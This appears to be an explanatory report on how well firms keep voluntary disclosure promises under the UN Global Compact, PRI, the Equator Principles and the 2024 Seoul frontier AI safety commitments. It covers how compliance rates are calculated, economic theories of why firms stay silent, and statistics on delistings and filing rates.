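# Do Firms Publish What They Promise? Compliance with Voluntary Disclosure Commitments, from Finance to Frontier AI

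## What firms promise to publish and how compliance is counted

A voluntary scheme is a set of standards that no law requires firms to follow. A firm that publicly joins one is a signatory. Many schemes ask signatories to behave in a certain way and to publish an account of how they behaved, usually once a year by a stated date. A signatory's promise to publish this account is a disclosure commitment. The reporting gap is the difference between what signatories promised to publish and what they published.

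Probably the best-known scheme of this kind is the UN Global Compact, in which companies pledge to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Investors have the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), and banks that finance dams, mines and pipelines have the Equator Principles. Technology companies adopted the practice later. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, in France, according to AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how it responds. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also publish model reports. These reports, often called system cards or model cards, each cover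 the testing and safeguards of a single model.

### How a scheme works

Governments, industry bodies and non-profit groups all sponsor schemes, and their rules differ widely. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compared the rules of more than 400 schemes, found that weak monitoring and enforcement let firms shirk even where the standard is strong. Sometimes the firms that must report also make the rules. Under the Equator Principles Association's *Governance Rules* (2022), for example, a material change to the principles needed two-thirds of the votes cast by member banks.

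The UN Global Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2025) requires a company to file two things each year between 1 April and 31 July: a standard statement of support from its chief executive, and either a long questionnaire or its own sustainability report (or both). A new member has a grace period and does not have to file anything until the calendar year after it joins. A company that joined in January 2025 therefore had until the end of July 2026, about a year and a half, before anyone could call it late.

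These schemes do little to check what their members report. The UN Global Compact's questionnaire software rejects submissions that leave a mandatory question blank, according to its *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide*, but nobody scores or ranks the answers. PRI acknowledges that it relies on what signatories report about themselves. The Equator Principles' office checks that each bank's report meets the minimum requirements but, according to its *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*, carries out no assurance, meaning an independent check that a report is accurate. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied a stricter scheme, the environmental management standard ISO 14001, whose members must submit to third-party audits.

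A company that misses the Global Compact's deadline appears on the public website as "non-communicating". It can recover its "active" status by filing late, up to 31 December. If it doesn't, the Global Compact delists it on 1 January, removing it from the membership list and publishing its name. Delisting is the heaviest penalty in the policy, but a delisted company can rejoin by applying again and submitting a completed report, which the Global Compact does not publish. PRI lists in its annual report the signatories it has delisted for failing to report, and gives them no second grace year if they return.

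### Five questions about one report

Suppose a bank has joined a scheme and promised a yearly report on the environmental reviews of the dams it finances. An outsider can ask:

1. Did the bank publish a report?
2. Did it publish by the deadline?
3. Does the report contain every item that the scheme requires?
4. Is the report accurate?
5. Did the bank do what the report describes?

People often confuse these questions, mostly by treating a yes to the first as a yes to the last, but the answers can easily differ. A bank could report, truthfully and on time, that it skipped the review on three dams out of ten, and it would still have broken the standard. Or it could review all ten dams carefully and publish nothing about it. In a statement carried by CSRwire, the Global Compact's own office acknowledged that a company that fails to report is not necessarily failing to implement the principles.

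A company can file a report with a scheme without publishing it. The Global Compact lets companies that joined in the second half of a year file their first report in "private mode", where only the Compact's staff can read it. A company that does this has fully met its obligation to the scheme, even though the public can't read its report. A parent company's report also automatically covers every linked subsidiary that has joined, so a count of compliant signatories can exceed the number of reports.

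Completeness is even harder to assess. Every Global Compact questionnaire that the software accepts is complete in the sense that each mandatory question has an answer. But for the quantitative questions, a company must give a figure only if it ticks "Known". The detailed questions on water, biodiversity, air pollution and circularity appear only if the company considers those topics material to its business, and it may choose "None". Two complete questionnaires can therefore contain very different amounts of information. A company that uploads its own sustainability report instead has no fixed list of questions to answer.

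The requirements for a complete report also change from year to year. In its 2025 cycle, PRI made only two modules of its reporting framework mandatory for signatories past their grace period, and those that had already reported publicly and met the minimum requirements could skip the rest. A completeness figure for 2025 would therefore not be directly comparable with one from a year when PRI required more.

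### Three rates and a worked example

Each of the first three questions has a numerical answer, calculated as a share of the signatories that owed a report. This group excludes members in their grace period. The filing rate is the share that published any report for the period, the on-time rate is the share that published by the deadline, and the completeness rate is the share whose report contains every required item.

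A hypothetical scheme has 100 signatories. Ten are in their grace period, so 90 must report. By the end of the year 72 have filed, 60 of them on time, and 27 of the 72 reports contain everything the scheme requires. The filing rate is 72/90, or 80%. The on-time rate is 60/90, or 67%, and the completeness rate is 27/90, or 30%. Dividing by all 100 signatories would lower the filing rate to 72% by counting the ten firms in their grace period as non-compliant.

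The rates show only that between 17% and 30% of firms filed a complete report on time. The number is 15 firms if all twelve late reports were complete, and 27 if none were. Narrowing this range requires the firm-by-firm records.

Now let the scheme delist the 18 firms that filed nothing, and calculate the rates again from the new membership list.

| | Firms | Share of the 90 that owed a report | Share of the 72 still on the list |
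|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 72 | 80% | 100% |
| Filed on time | 60 | 67% | 83% |
| Filed a complete report | 27 | 30% | 38% |

An analyst who downloads the Global Compact's list in early January will find only companies that have filed a report, perhaps five months late, or joined too recently to owe one. The scheme has enforced its rule, arguably as it should, by removing the companies that failed to file. Because those companies are no longer in the denominator, the filing rate rises to 100% without any new reports.

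The distortion grows over time. In the scheme's second year, all 82 remaining members owe a report, including the ten whose grace period has ended. If 70 of them file, the filing rate among current members is 70/82, or 85%, up from 80% the year before, even though the public has received two fewer reports. Measured against the 100 firms that originally joined, the rate is 70%.

To keep delisted firms in the count, an analyst can follow a cohort, meaning every firm that had joined by a given date, whether or not the scheme still lists it. Delisted firms then still count as failures to report. The method needs old membership lists, or at least the names of the firms that left, and a decision about how to treat different kinds of exit. A bankrupt firm can hardly report. A firm that withdrew openly doesn't report either, but it is no longer breaking a promise, so a careful count lists it separately.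 Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* described such a withdrawal by JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America, which chose to leave the Equator Principles. Lists can also grow, and late joiners may not have owed a report at the same date as the founders. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), for example, gained additional signatories in February 2025, some nine months after the original announcement.

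### Escape clauses and vague promises

Often nobody outside the firm can tell whether a required item is missing, because the promise contains an escape clause, which excuses a signatory from publishing something under conditions that the signatory is best placed to judge. The example so far has assumed that anyone can tell.

Client consent is one such condition. Banks that follow the Equator Principles (2019) must submit the names of the projects they finance, but only "subject to obtaining client consent", and only if local law allows it and the bank incurs no additional liability in certain jurisdictions. If a project's name is missing, the published report doesn't show whether the client refused or the bank never asked. When several banks lend to one project, outsiders can sometimes compare their reports to test whether the client's refusal explains a missing name. Geelen and Brightwell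 (2018) found in *The seven biggest problems with current reporting under the Equator Principles* that ten banks had named the Dakota Access Pipeline while two others in the same lending group had not. A blanket refusal by the client is a poor explanation for that difference, though the two banks may still have asked for consent.

Confidentiality clauses similarly leave the firm to weigh its own interests. In the Seoul commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, the companies promise public transparency except where it would make the risks worse or expose commercially sensitive details "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". There are decent reasons for such an exception, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon should probably stay private. But the text doesn't specify who decides what is disproportionate, so in practice each company decides for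 itself.

The phrase "where appropriate" can remove all obligation from a promise. Under the Equator Principles, banks will "where appropriate" encourage clients to publish a summary of the alternatives they considered for a project. A bank that has never encouraged any client to do this can reply that it was never appropriate, and it is hard to think of any evidence that would prove a breach.

Escape clauses make a completeness rate depend on whether the scorer accepts the exemptions that firms claim. In the invented scheme, 45 of the 72 reports lacked something. If 25 of those 45 omitted only items for which the firm claimed an exemption, a scorer who counts every omission gets 27/90, or 30%, while one who accepts every claim gets 52/90, or 58%. Schemes can narrow this gap by making firms state which exemption they used and why. Under the Equator Principles Association's 2022 rules, a bank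 that could not submit project names had to give the secretariat a justification. The website would then show a summary of it, so readers could count the exemptions even if they could not check them.

Vague commitments are hard to score even when they contain no exemption. Anyone can check whether a firm kept a promise to "publish a report by 31 July", but the Seoul signatories also affirmed a commitment to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, with no deadline or minimum contents. It is unclear whether a single web page would satisfy that. Their promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline and a list of contents, but what counts as a framework is still open to dispute. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for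 severe risks. A more lenient scorer might have given IBM credit. With sixteen original signatories, one such decision changes the filing rate by about six percentage points, so a fair scorer has to publish the rule for deciding these cases along with the score.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic and political theory deals with the incentives that might lead a firm to sign a promise it does not intend to keep, and with the rule changes that would alter its choice. A model can show that silence is rational under certain assumptions, but finding out how many firms actually stay silent requires other evidence.

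Membership records come closest to a full count. The scheme's office knows who joined and who filed, so researchers can use its records to answer the first two of the five questions for every signatory. The records contain little about the reports' contents. They are also subject to the denominator problem, and they can be lost. Geelen and Brightwell noted in 2018 that the Equator Principles' website kept only the two most recent years of reports.

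Academics, consultants and campaign groups have checked whether reports are complete by reading them against the list of required items. A reader who also has an independent record of the same facts, such as a commercial database of loans, can check accuracy too. These checks tend to use small samples, and campaigners may well choose the reports they expect to be bad, so the failure rate in a hand-picked sample should not be treated as the rate for the whole membership.

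Comparisons between schemes with and without enforcement are the best evidence on whether audits or sanctions change anything. But they are prone to selection bias, because a scheme that audits its members will put off firms with something to hide, and the firms that do join might have reported well without audits. Comparing the same firms before and after a rule change helps, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

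The fifth question, conduct, is the hardest to answer from outside the firm. Outsiders cannot settle it by reading the firm's published documents more closely. They need either access to internal files and staff, as an auditor has, or independent evidence of what the firm did, and where neither exists they do not know how it acted.

Scoring studies, which are common in AI, check what each firm has published against a list of criteria and award points. This method can be used to compare documents that follow no common standard, and it captures differences in quality that a yes-or-no count misses. The scores depend heavily on which criteria the scorers chose and how they weighted them. An average score also differs from a completeness rate. If a scheme requires twenty items and every signatory omits exactly one, the average score is 95% and the completeness rate is zero.

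## Why a firm might join a scheme and not report

Economists have a well-known argument that, under strong assumptions, firms will publish what they know without any scheme or law to make them. If those assumptions held in practice, there would be hardly any reporting gap to measure. Each one that fails gives some firms a reason to stay silent.

### The argument that silence doesn't pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, can't lie about it, and can print it on the label for free. If the label is blank, a buyer can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with, say, three apples would have written "at least three" and charged accordingly. Similarly, a label that reads "at least six" means exactly six,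 because a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer assumes the worst that the label allows, so a seller who knows this does best to print the true number. Grossman's seller has no competitors, so the pressure to disclose comes entirely from the buyer's suspicion.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and who can each choose whether to reveal their own.

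1. At first only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The silent students lie between 2.0 and 3.8, so an outsider assumes that a silent student has the average of that range, 2.9.
2. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now look worse than they are, so they reveal their grades too. The assumed grade of a silent student falls to 2.45.
3. Everyone above 2.45 reveals, the assumed grade falls to about 2.23, and the process continues until silence means 2.0.

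If readers judge silent firms by the average of their group, the best firm in any silent group gains by reporting. In a scheme for banks that finance dams, the bank that reviewed all ten of its dams would publish first, then the bank that reviewed nine, and so on, until everyone took silence to mean that a bank had reviewed none.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which the buyer treats anything the seller withholds with "extreme skepticism". The buyer is just as skeptical of vague statements. If a seller says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may conclude that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

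### Where the chain breaks

Grossman and Milgrom both assumed that sellers tell the truth, because buyers can check what they say. Grossman explicitly set aside claims such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which are too vague to verify. Many voluntary schemes don't verify members' reports, so a bank that reviewed three dams could publish much the same reassuring prose as a bank that reviewed ten. The better bank then can't distinguish itself by reporting, so the argument fails at its first step.

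Disclosure also costs something. In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, a firm reveals its news only if the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose that revealing grades costs a student the equivalent of *c* grade points. Unravelling now stops at a threshold *T*, where a student gains exactly as much from revealing as from silence:

*T* − *c* = the average grade of all students below *T*

For grades spread evenly from 2.0 upwards, the average below *T* is (2.0 + *T*)/2, so *T* = 2.0 + 2*c*. If *c* is 0.3, the threshold is 2.6 and the bottom 30% of students stay silent. Outsiders correctly assume that these students average 2.3. A student with a 2.5 knows her grade is higher than that, but revealing it would leave her with only 2.2 after the cost. If the cost is 1.0 or more, no student reveals her grade.

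A firm may withhold information simply because producing and checking it takes work. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, considered the loss of commercially valuable information arguably the most compelling disclosure cost. Smith points out that companies often black out passages in the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. They know what the contracts say, so ignorance can't explain the omissions.

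Sometimes, however, outsiders can't tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In the model Smith takes from Dye's paper, some managers have no information yet and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them. Suppose one student in five has no grades yet. The threshold is then about 2.62, and roughly 31% of the students who do have grades keep quiet, even though revealing them would cost nothing. If half the students have no grades, the threshold rises to about 2.83.

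A disclosure commitment with a deadline should prevent a firm from excusing its silence on the grounds that it may not have the information. If a signatory promised to collect and publish the information by 31 July and has published nothing by 1 August, it has broken its promise, whether it withheld the information or failed to collect it. Grace periods and promises without dates make the excuse available again.

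Readers' attention is limited too. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the salesman has more facts than the buyer can absorb, and he reports only the most favourable ones. The buyer can infer that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one he heard, but doesn't learn what they are. Someone with two hundred sustainability reports to read is in a similar position, and may not notice that another firm's report is missing.

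These models can also predict too little disclosure. Smith cites an estimate by Bertomeu and colleagues that managers publish unfavourable forecasts more often than the models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if they delay.

The models also leave it unclear why a firm would promise in advance to publish. In Smith's account, investors value firms correctly on average whether or not the firms disclose. A firm that doesn't yet know its own news therefore expects only a cost from disclosure, and would rather commit to never disclosing. Verrecchia suggests that disclosure can also narrow the information gap between investors, a benefit this account leaves out. Another benefit of joining a scheme is that the firm can call itself a member.

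### Clubs and free riders

Political scientists often analyse voluntary schemes as clubs, whose benefits are open to every member but can be withheld from outsiders. One member's use of these benefits doesn't leave less for the others. For example, a hundredth bank can put the scheme's logo on its website while the other ninety-nine continue to use it. For Potoski and Prakash, the main such benefit is the club's good reputation, which compensates firms for the costs of joining and following the rules. In an earlier conference paper, Potoski and Prakash (2003) argued that this reputation is what a firm gains by joining an effective club rather than taking the same actions alone.

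Prakash and Potoski stress in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that joining a scheme and complying with it are separate decisions. A firm that has joined can still shirk, and whether it does probably depends on monitoring and enforcement. Delmas and Keller (2005) describe a free-rider problem in which some firms benefit from others' efforts without contributing, and most voluntary programmes have no explicit sanctions against them. But they also cite the economist Mancur Olson's point that some firms will contribute whatever the others do, because their own benefit is large enough. A bank whose biggest clients read its report every year might be one of these firms.

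Weak members hurt diligent ones, because outsiders who can't tell them apart judge them together. Diligent members therefore have a reason to support audits, publicity and sanctions, whether in an association of banks or the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. But they may not have the votes, since under the Equator Principles' two-thirds rule, for example, a little over a third of the votes cast could block a stricter standard.

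### Joining for show, and joining to keep the law away

A firm can also join a scheme and not report without deciding to free-ride. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal policies because others expect them to, and then keep those policies apart from their daily work. They called this decoupling. A bank's sustainability office, for example, might join a scheme in good faith while the lending department carries on as before. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap between policy and practice.

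Decoupling explains reports with little content better than it explains missing reports. A firm that joined a scheme for appearances has a good reason to keep filing something, because an annual report helps keep up those appearances. The strongest sign of decoupling would be a firm that reports on time for many years without changing what it does.

Some firms join a scheme to forestall regulation, a strategy the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell have studied. Campaigners must spend money and effort to get a law passed, so an industry needs to do only enough to make the campaign not worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the campaigners and the campaign would cost them 30. If firms voluntarily deliver 21 of the 50, the law would add only 29, less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners don't pursue it. The industry then avoids more than half of what the law would have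 required.

A firm gets political credit for a disclosure commitment when it signs, often at a well-publicised event, but its first report may fall due more than a year later. By then lawmakers may have turned to other issues. The threat of a law also applies to the whole industry, so each firm would prefer that the others do the work of removing it.

But a political motive can also encourage reporting. In the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, an Alcoa executive explained why the aluminium company decided to testify in favour of a mandatory climate law. He wanted the law to take account of past progress when it allocated emissions permits, and Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level. A company that wants credit for past cuts has good reason to document them.

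### A model of joining and reporting

A numerical example shows how these motives combine. Suppose joining a scheme brings a firm a benefit of 15, in units that count both money and reputation. Reporting costs 10 and brings 2 in extra goodwill. A firm that joins but does not report loses 20 if somebody notices and nothing otherwise. A firm that stays out gets zero.

A member that reports gets 15 − 10 + 2 = 7. A member that stays silent gets 15 minus the expected penalty. If the chance of being noticed is 20%, that is 15 − 4 = 11, so the firm does better by staying silent. At 60% it is 15 − 12 = 3, so the firm reports. The two choices are equal at 40%, where the expected penalty matches the 8 that the firm saves by not reporting.

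A firm that doesn't report risks its reputation only if someone whose opinion matters to it notices. The scheme's own office always knows who has filed, but being listed as "non-communicating" does a company little harm if its customers never visit the website. Delisting may not be much of a penalty either if the firm can rejoin the following year. The same logic applies to programmes with legal backing. According to the Smart Prosperity Institute, many firms misreport their emissions mainly because audits are unlikely and penalties are low.

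A firm for which reporting costs 20 would end up with 15 − 20 + 2 = −3 if it reported. Even with a 60% chance of being noticed, it prefers silence, which yields 3. If the penalty rises from 20 to 35, silence yields 15 − 21 = −6, and the firm leaves the scheme. No penalty would make it report, because reporting leaves it worse off than never having joined. In this model, sanctions can make a firm report only if its reporting cost is below 17; if the cost is higher, sanctions can only make the firm leave.

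The effect on a scheme with 100 members, 70 of them with the lower cost and 30 with the higher, looks like this:

| Chance of notice | Penalty | The 70 lower-cost firms | The 30 higher-cost firms | Members | Reports | Filing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | Silent | Silent | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 35 | Silent | Silent | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 20 | Report | Silent | 100 | 70 | 70% |
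| 60% | 35 | Report | Leave | 70 | 70 | 100% |

Raising the penalty has no effect while few people are watching. Once enough are, a higher penalty raises the filing rate to 100%, but only because 30 firms leave the scheme, as they do under delisting. This can still be useful, since membership becomes a more reliable sign that a firm reports, though the public learns nothing more about the firms that left. Cheaper reporting could bring them back. If a standard template cut their cost from 20 to 16, they would have a net gain of 1 from joining and reporting, and all 100 firms would report at the higher penalty.

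Real schemes may face a similar trade-off between strictness and size. In *Government Clubs*, Nash found that the government-run environmental programmes offering the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, and looked for an explanation in the programmes' design. Stricter entry requirements could explain this pattern, but comparing programmes can't show that any one of them shrank because it became stricter.

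The model so far treats the benefit of joining as fixed, but that benefit depends on the scheme's reputation, which depends on what its members do. Suppose each member that doesn't report reduces the benefit by 0.1 for everyone, and nobody is watching. A single firm that stops reporting loses 0.1 and saves 8, so it stops. If all 100 firms do the same, the benefit falls from 15 to 5, and each firm ends up with 5 instead of the 7 it would have had if they had all reported. The members would therefore be better off with a rule that forced them all to report, even though each would gain by breaking it.

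A firm can also file a thin report. Suppose this costs 5, brings a benefit of 1 and has a 10% chance of drawing the penalty of 20. It then yields 15 − 5 + 1 − 2 = 9. If silence has a 20% chance of being noticed, it yields 11, so silence is better. If that chance is 60%, a thin report yields more than either silence or a full report, for both lower-cost and higher-cost firms. A scheme that penalises only missing reports could therefore reach a filing rate of 100% and a completeness rate of zero.

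These numbers are invented, and real firms rarely know the chance that anyone will notice. They face the same comparison, but the exact thresholds may differ.

### Innocent reasons for silence

The model does not distinguish between a firm that would find reporting hard because it has something to hide and one that would find it hard because nobody has time to write the report. Much of the work of reporting is the same whatever the size of the firm. A multinational can give a questionnaire to a department, but in a company of fifteen people the job may fall to the person who also does the accounts. If that person leaves shortly before the report is due, it may well not appear.

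New members have to learn what the scheme requires and start collecting the figures, perhaps from suppliers who have never measured them. A first report might therefore cost 20 and a third only 10. This is a good reason for grace periods, since a firm that misses its first deadline may sincerely intend to report but not yet have its data in order.

Confidentiality and safety can justify leaving some things out, and the escape clauses allow for this. A firm may also prefer to conceal good news. Smith notes that evidence of strong demand for a product can attract new competitors. Other facts are hard to convey. Grossman's example was a doctor who would have to give a patient years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers.

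However, confidentiality is a much better excuse for omitting an item than for not reporting at all. A bank that can't name its clients can still report how many projects it financed, and a bank that financed none can report that.

### What the evidence can test

If unravelling works, few signatories should stay silent, and outsiders should punish those that do. Investors or customers would leave a company once they heard that a scheme had delisted it. If nobody reacts, the scheme lacks the audience that unravelling depends on.

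If disclosure costs keep firms from reporting, silent firms should have worse hidden results than firms that report, or more to lose to competitors. *An Empirical Assessment of Voluntary Disclosure Theory* drew two predictions from the work of Verrecchia and Dye: a firm discloses once its performance passes a threshold, and it discloses more when it is more sensitive to outsiders' opinions. The comparison has to use hidden results because, as Smith shows in a standard version of Dye's model, a firm's known average quality doesn't affect how likely it is to disclose, since investors have already taken it into account. Evidence that firms known to be well run report more often would therefore only weakly support the theory.

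If firms are free-riding, both the filing rate and the number of reports should rise when a scheme starts to check, name or remove silent members. If firms are decoupling, filing rates should be high, completeness rates should be low, and conduct should change little after they join. If firms joined to forestall a law, signatures should cluster while lawmakers are considering one, and reporting should decline when the threat recedes.

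If the innocent explanations are right, small and new members should miss deadlines most often, many of them should file late rather than never, and their reporting rates should improve with practice. Firms that don't report should also behave no worse than firms that do.

Firm size is probably the easiest of these characteristics to look up, but it can't by itself distinguish innocent neglect from free-riding. Both explanations predict that small firms will report less, because small firms have fewer staff to write reports and fewer people watching them. Their response to publicity is more informative. If a scheme starts naming members that haven't reported and the small firms promptly file, most of them could probably have done so all along. If they leave or still don't report, a shortage of staff becomes a more plausible explanation.

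## Membership records of the UN Global Compact and the Principles for Responsible Investment

The UN Global Compact names the companies it removes for not reporting, and PRI publishes yearly figures on how many investors report. Both schemes have changed their rules and how they count, so trends in their figures are easy to misread.

### How the Global Compact's penalties changed

Every company in the Global Compact must file a yearly report, the Communication on Progress. The scheme opened in 2000 and introduced penalties for not reporting in 2004, as part of a package of rules called the Integrity Measures. Removing a company originally took about two years. According to the UN Global Compact's *630 Companies Delisted as Part of Integrity Measures* (2008), a company that missed one deadline appeared on the website as "non-communicating". If it missed a second in a row, it became "inactive",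 and the Global Compact removed it after a further year. CSRwire reported that inactive companies could not attend the scheme's events or use its name and logo.

The UN Global Compact now delists a company after one missed report. Under its *2026 Step by Step CoP Submission Guide*, a company that skips its 2026 report will be delisted on 1 January 2027. A company eight months late with its report would have stayed listed in 2008 but would be delisted today. The number of delistings can therefore rise even if companies report no worse than before.

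The deadlines have changed too. Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008* described a rule that gave each company a year from joining to file its first report, so deadlines fell throughout the year. All companies now share one deadline and one removal date.

### Two decades of removals

It is uncertain when the UN Global Compact began delisting companies. Its *335 Companies Delisted as Part of Quality Drive* (2006) announced the removal of 335 companies in October 2006. But its 2008 statement dated the first use of the delisting policy to January 2008 and left those 335 out of its total.

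| Period | Who is counted | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | Companies | 394 |
| January to June 2008 | Companies | 630 |
| January 2008 to October 2009 | Companies | 1,005 |
| 2014 | Companies | 657 |
| November 2016 | Non-business participants | Over 2,300 |
| All years to September 2017 | Companies | 7,448 |
| All years to August 2024 | All types, for not reporting | 16,095 |
| All years to spring 2025 | All types, for any reason | 19,165 |
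| All years to spring 2026 | All types, for any reason | 20,671 |

Removals are a poor guide to how many companies fail to report in a given year. Figures from the UN Global Compact (2013) give a rough filing rate for the first half of 2013. Of the 3,288 companies that owed a report, 2,233 (68%) submitted one. The scheme expelled only 99 companies in those six months, because expulsion required at least two consecutive years without a report. Measured by expulsions, non-compliance would have been 3% rather than about 32%. The true figure may have been higher, since some of the 2,233 reports could have been late ones from an earlier period.

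Many of the companies that missed a report in early 2013 were probably late or disorganised rather than giving up on reporting. About 1,055 companies missed a report in that half-year, and any that also missed their next one would have faced expulsion a year later. The UN Global Compact expelled 657 companies in 2014, 372 of them in the second half, so it expelled 285 in the first (UN Global Compact, 2015). If companies kept roughly the same deadlines, about three-quarters of the 1,055 had either caught up a year later or left for another reason. This fits the innocent explanations for missed reports, but it isn't strong evidence, because the published totals don't follow individual companies.

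The losses look much worse over a longer period. Larsen (2015), in *The delisting dilemma*, used the Global Compact's own data on every company that joined from 2000 to the end of 2014. Over 13,000 had joined, including those later delisted, and only 8,300 were still active, so about 36% had dropped out or stopped reporting.

The same calculation can be done roughly for two other dates. In June 2008 the scheme had 4,619 business participants and had delisted 630, or 12% of the two groups combined. By September 2017 it had expelled 7,448, or about 45%, and somewhat more than 9,000 remained, according to Colby's *Companies Not Living Up to UN Sustainable Development Vows*. Neither percentage is exact, since some companies may have rejoined and others may have left without being expelled, but the increase is far too large to be explained by this.

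The Global Compact pointed out in announcements in 2008, 2013 and 2015 that more companies were joining than leaving. In the second half of 2014, for example, 729 joined and it expelled 372. But a scheme can grow every year in this way and still lose nearly half of the companies that ever signed up.

### Charities, universities and other non-business members

The Global Compact also admits charities, universities and business associations. They did not have to report until October 2013, when the scheme began to require a report every two years. An organisation that misses its report has one more year before the scheme removes it, so the first removals came in late 2016.

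Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, compared two of the UN Global Compact's monthly bulletins. There were 5,332 non-business participants in the October issue and 2,983 active ones in the November issue. Rasche put the loss at more than 2,300 organisations, or almost 43%. He also noted that three weeks later the Global Compact still hadn't mentioned the loss on its news page.

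That percentage isn't a yearly failure rate, because the scheme had just applied its first reporting deadline to organisations that had joined over some sixteen years, many of them when members didn't have to report. Some may no longer have existed. Still, Rasche described the report as "rather basic", so the work involved can hardly explain why so many organisations didn't send one.

These removals also inflate any total that combines companies with other participants. A copy of the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* from August 2024 listed 16,095 names, including a Spanish social cooperative, the Finnish branch of a youth organisation and Green Cross Korea. Newspapers or researchers could easily take all 16,095 for companies.

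### What the newest registers count

The UN Global Compact's published total of delisted participants rose by about 3,000 between August 2024 and spring 2025, to 19,165. Part of the increase must come from the companies it delisted on 1 January 2025. But the definition also changed, because older copies of the page list participants removed "for failure to communicate progress", while later copies cover every reason in the delisting policy.

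The UN Global Compact can remove participants for conduct unrelated to the yearly report. Under its *Delisting and Rejoining Policy* (2024), a participant has two months to respond when a third party raises concerns about it with the Global Compact's office. If it doesn't, it may be listed as "non-communicating", the same label the scheme uses for a missing report. According to Colby, the scheme has also expelled companies that earn money from tobacco or from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Without the reason for each removal, nobody can calculate how many of the 20,671 participants on the UN Global Compact's list in spring 2026 had failed to report.

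The register allows a rough estimate of the filing rate for 2025. Companies worldwide submitted 11,529 reports that year, according to the UN Global Compact Network Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Facts & Figures from the 2025 CoP*. The list of delisted participants grew by 1,506 between the 2025 and 2026 copies, a period that includes the removals of 1 January 2026. If all 1,506 were companies that owed a report and never sent it, the filing rate was 11,529 out of 13,035, or 88%.

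The real rate would be higher if many of the 1,506 were charities or had broken some other rule. It would be lower if companies that rejoin disappear from the register, or if companies that didn't want to report withdrew before the scheme could delist them. The estimate is also based on a filing deadline of the end of December, while the 68% for 2013 referred to reports received within the half-year, so comparing the two can't show that reporting has improved.

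### Which companies get delisted

Most of the 7,448 companies expelled by September 2017 were small or medium-sized, and they were mainly in Europe. Cecilie Hultmann, an official at the Global Compact, told Colby that they may not have had the resources to prepare a report.

Most expelled companies are small, but that doesn't mean small companies are more likely to be expelled. If 80% of members and 80% of expelled companies are small, small companies are expelled at the same rate as others. Similarly, Europe may have had the most expulsions only because it had the most members. The register lists each participant's type, country and date of removal, so researchers can calculate expulsion rates if they have the same details for the companies that stayed.

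A participant's size also depends on which part of a business signs up. An undated report, Vita's *Global Compact gets tough*, named units of Allianz, Barclays, GlaxoSmithKline and Nordea among more than 2,000 expelled companies. A small branch in Gambia or Latvia may have few staff, but its parent is unlikely to lack the resources to report. Such cases should be rarer now that a parent's report covers its linked subsidiaries. Vita also wrote that the companies had failed to meet the scheme's principles, but the Global Compact expelled them under its delisting policy for not reporting.

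When a small company stops filing, the public may lose its only source of information about that company's conduct. In Switzerland and Liechtenstein, 42% of small and medium-sized participants publish no sustainability report other than the one they send to the Global Compact.

### Reporting to PRI

PRI's signatories are mostly investment managers and asset owners such as pension funds. Both groups must report each year after a one-year grace period. Service providers, such as data firms, have not had to report since 2021, so a filing rate has to exclude them. They made up 495 of the 5,261 signatories at the end of March 2025, according to PRI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

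PRI is stricter about lateness than the Global Compact. It doesn't accept reports after the deadline unless it has granted an extension, and a signatory that doesn't submit a required report enters the delisting process immediately. In the 2025 cycle, such signatories had until 11 September to appeal to the board, which was to decide by 24 October.

PRI has changed the reporting duty itself almost every year since 2023:

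| Cycle | Who had to report | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All investors past their grace period | 78% of those eligible reported |
| 2024 | Mainly investors that had not reported, or had fallen short of the minimum requirements, in 2023 | 65% of those eligible reported |
| 2025 | All investors past their grace period, but most had to complete only two short modules | 98% of mandatory submissions completed |

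Most investors no longer had to report in 2024, so the fall to 65% that year doesn't mean that more of them broke their promise. Of the 4,668 eligible investors, 3,051 reported, 1,627 of them voluntarily. PRI seems to count investors in their grace period as eligible, since it had only 4,766 investor signatories in total the following March. If it also counted them in 2023, the 78% for that year understates compliance among investors that had to report.

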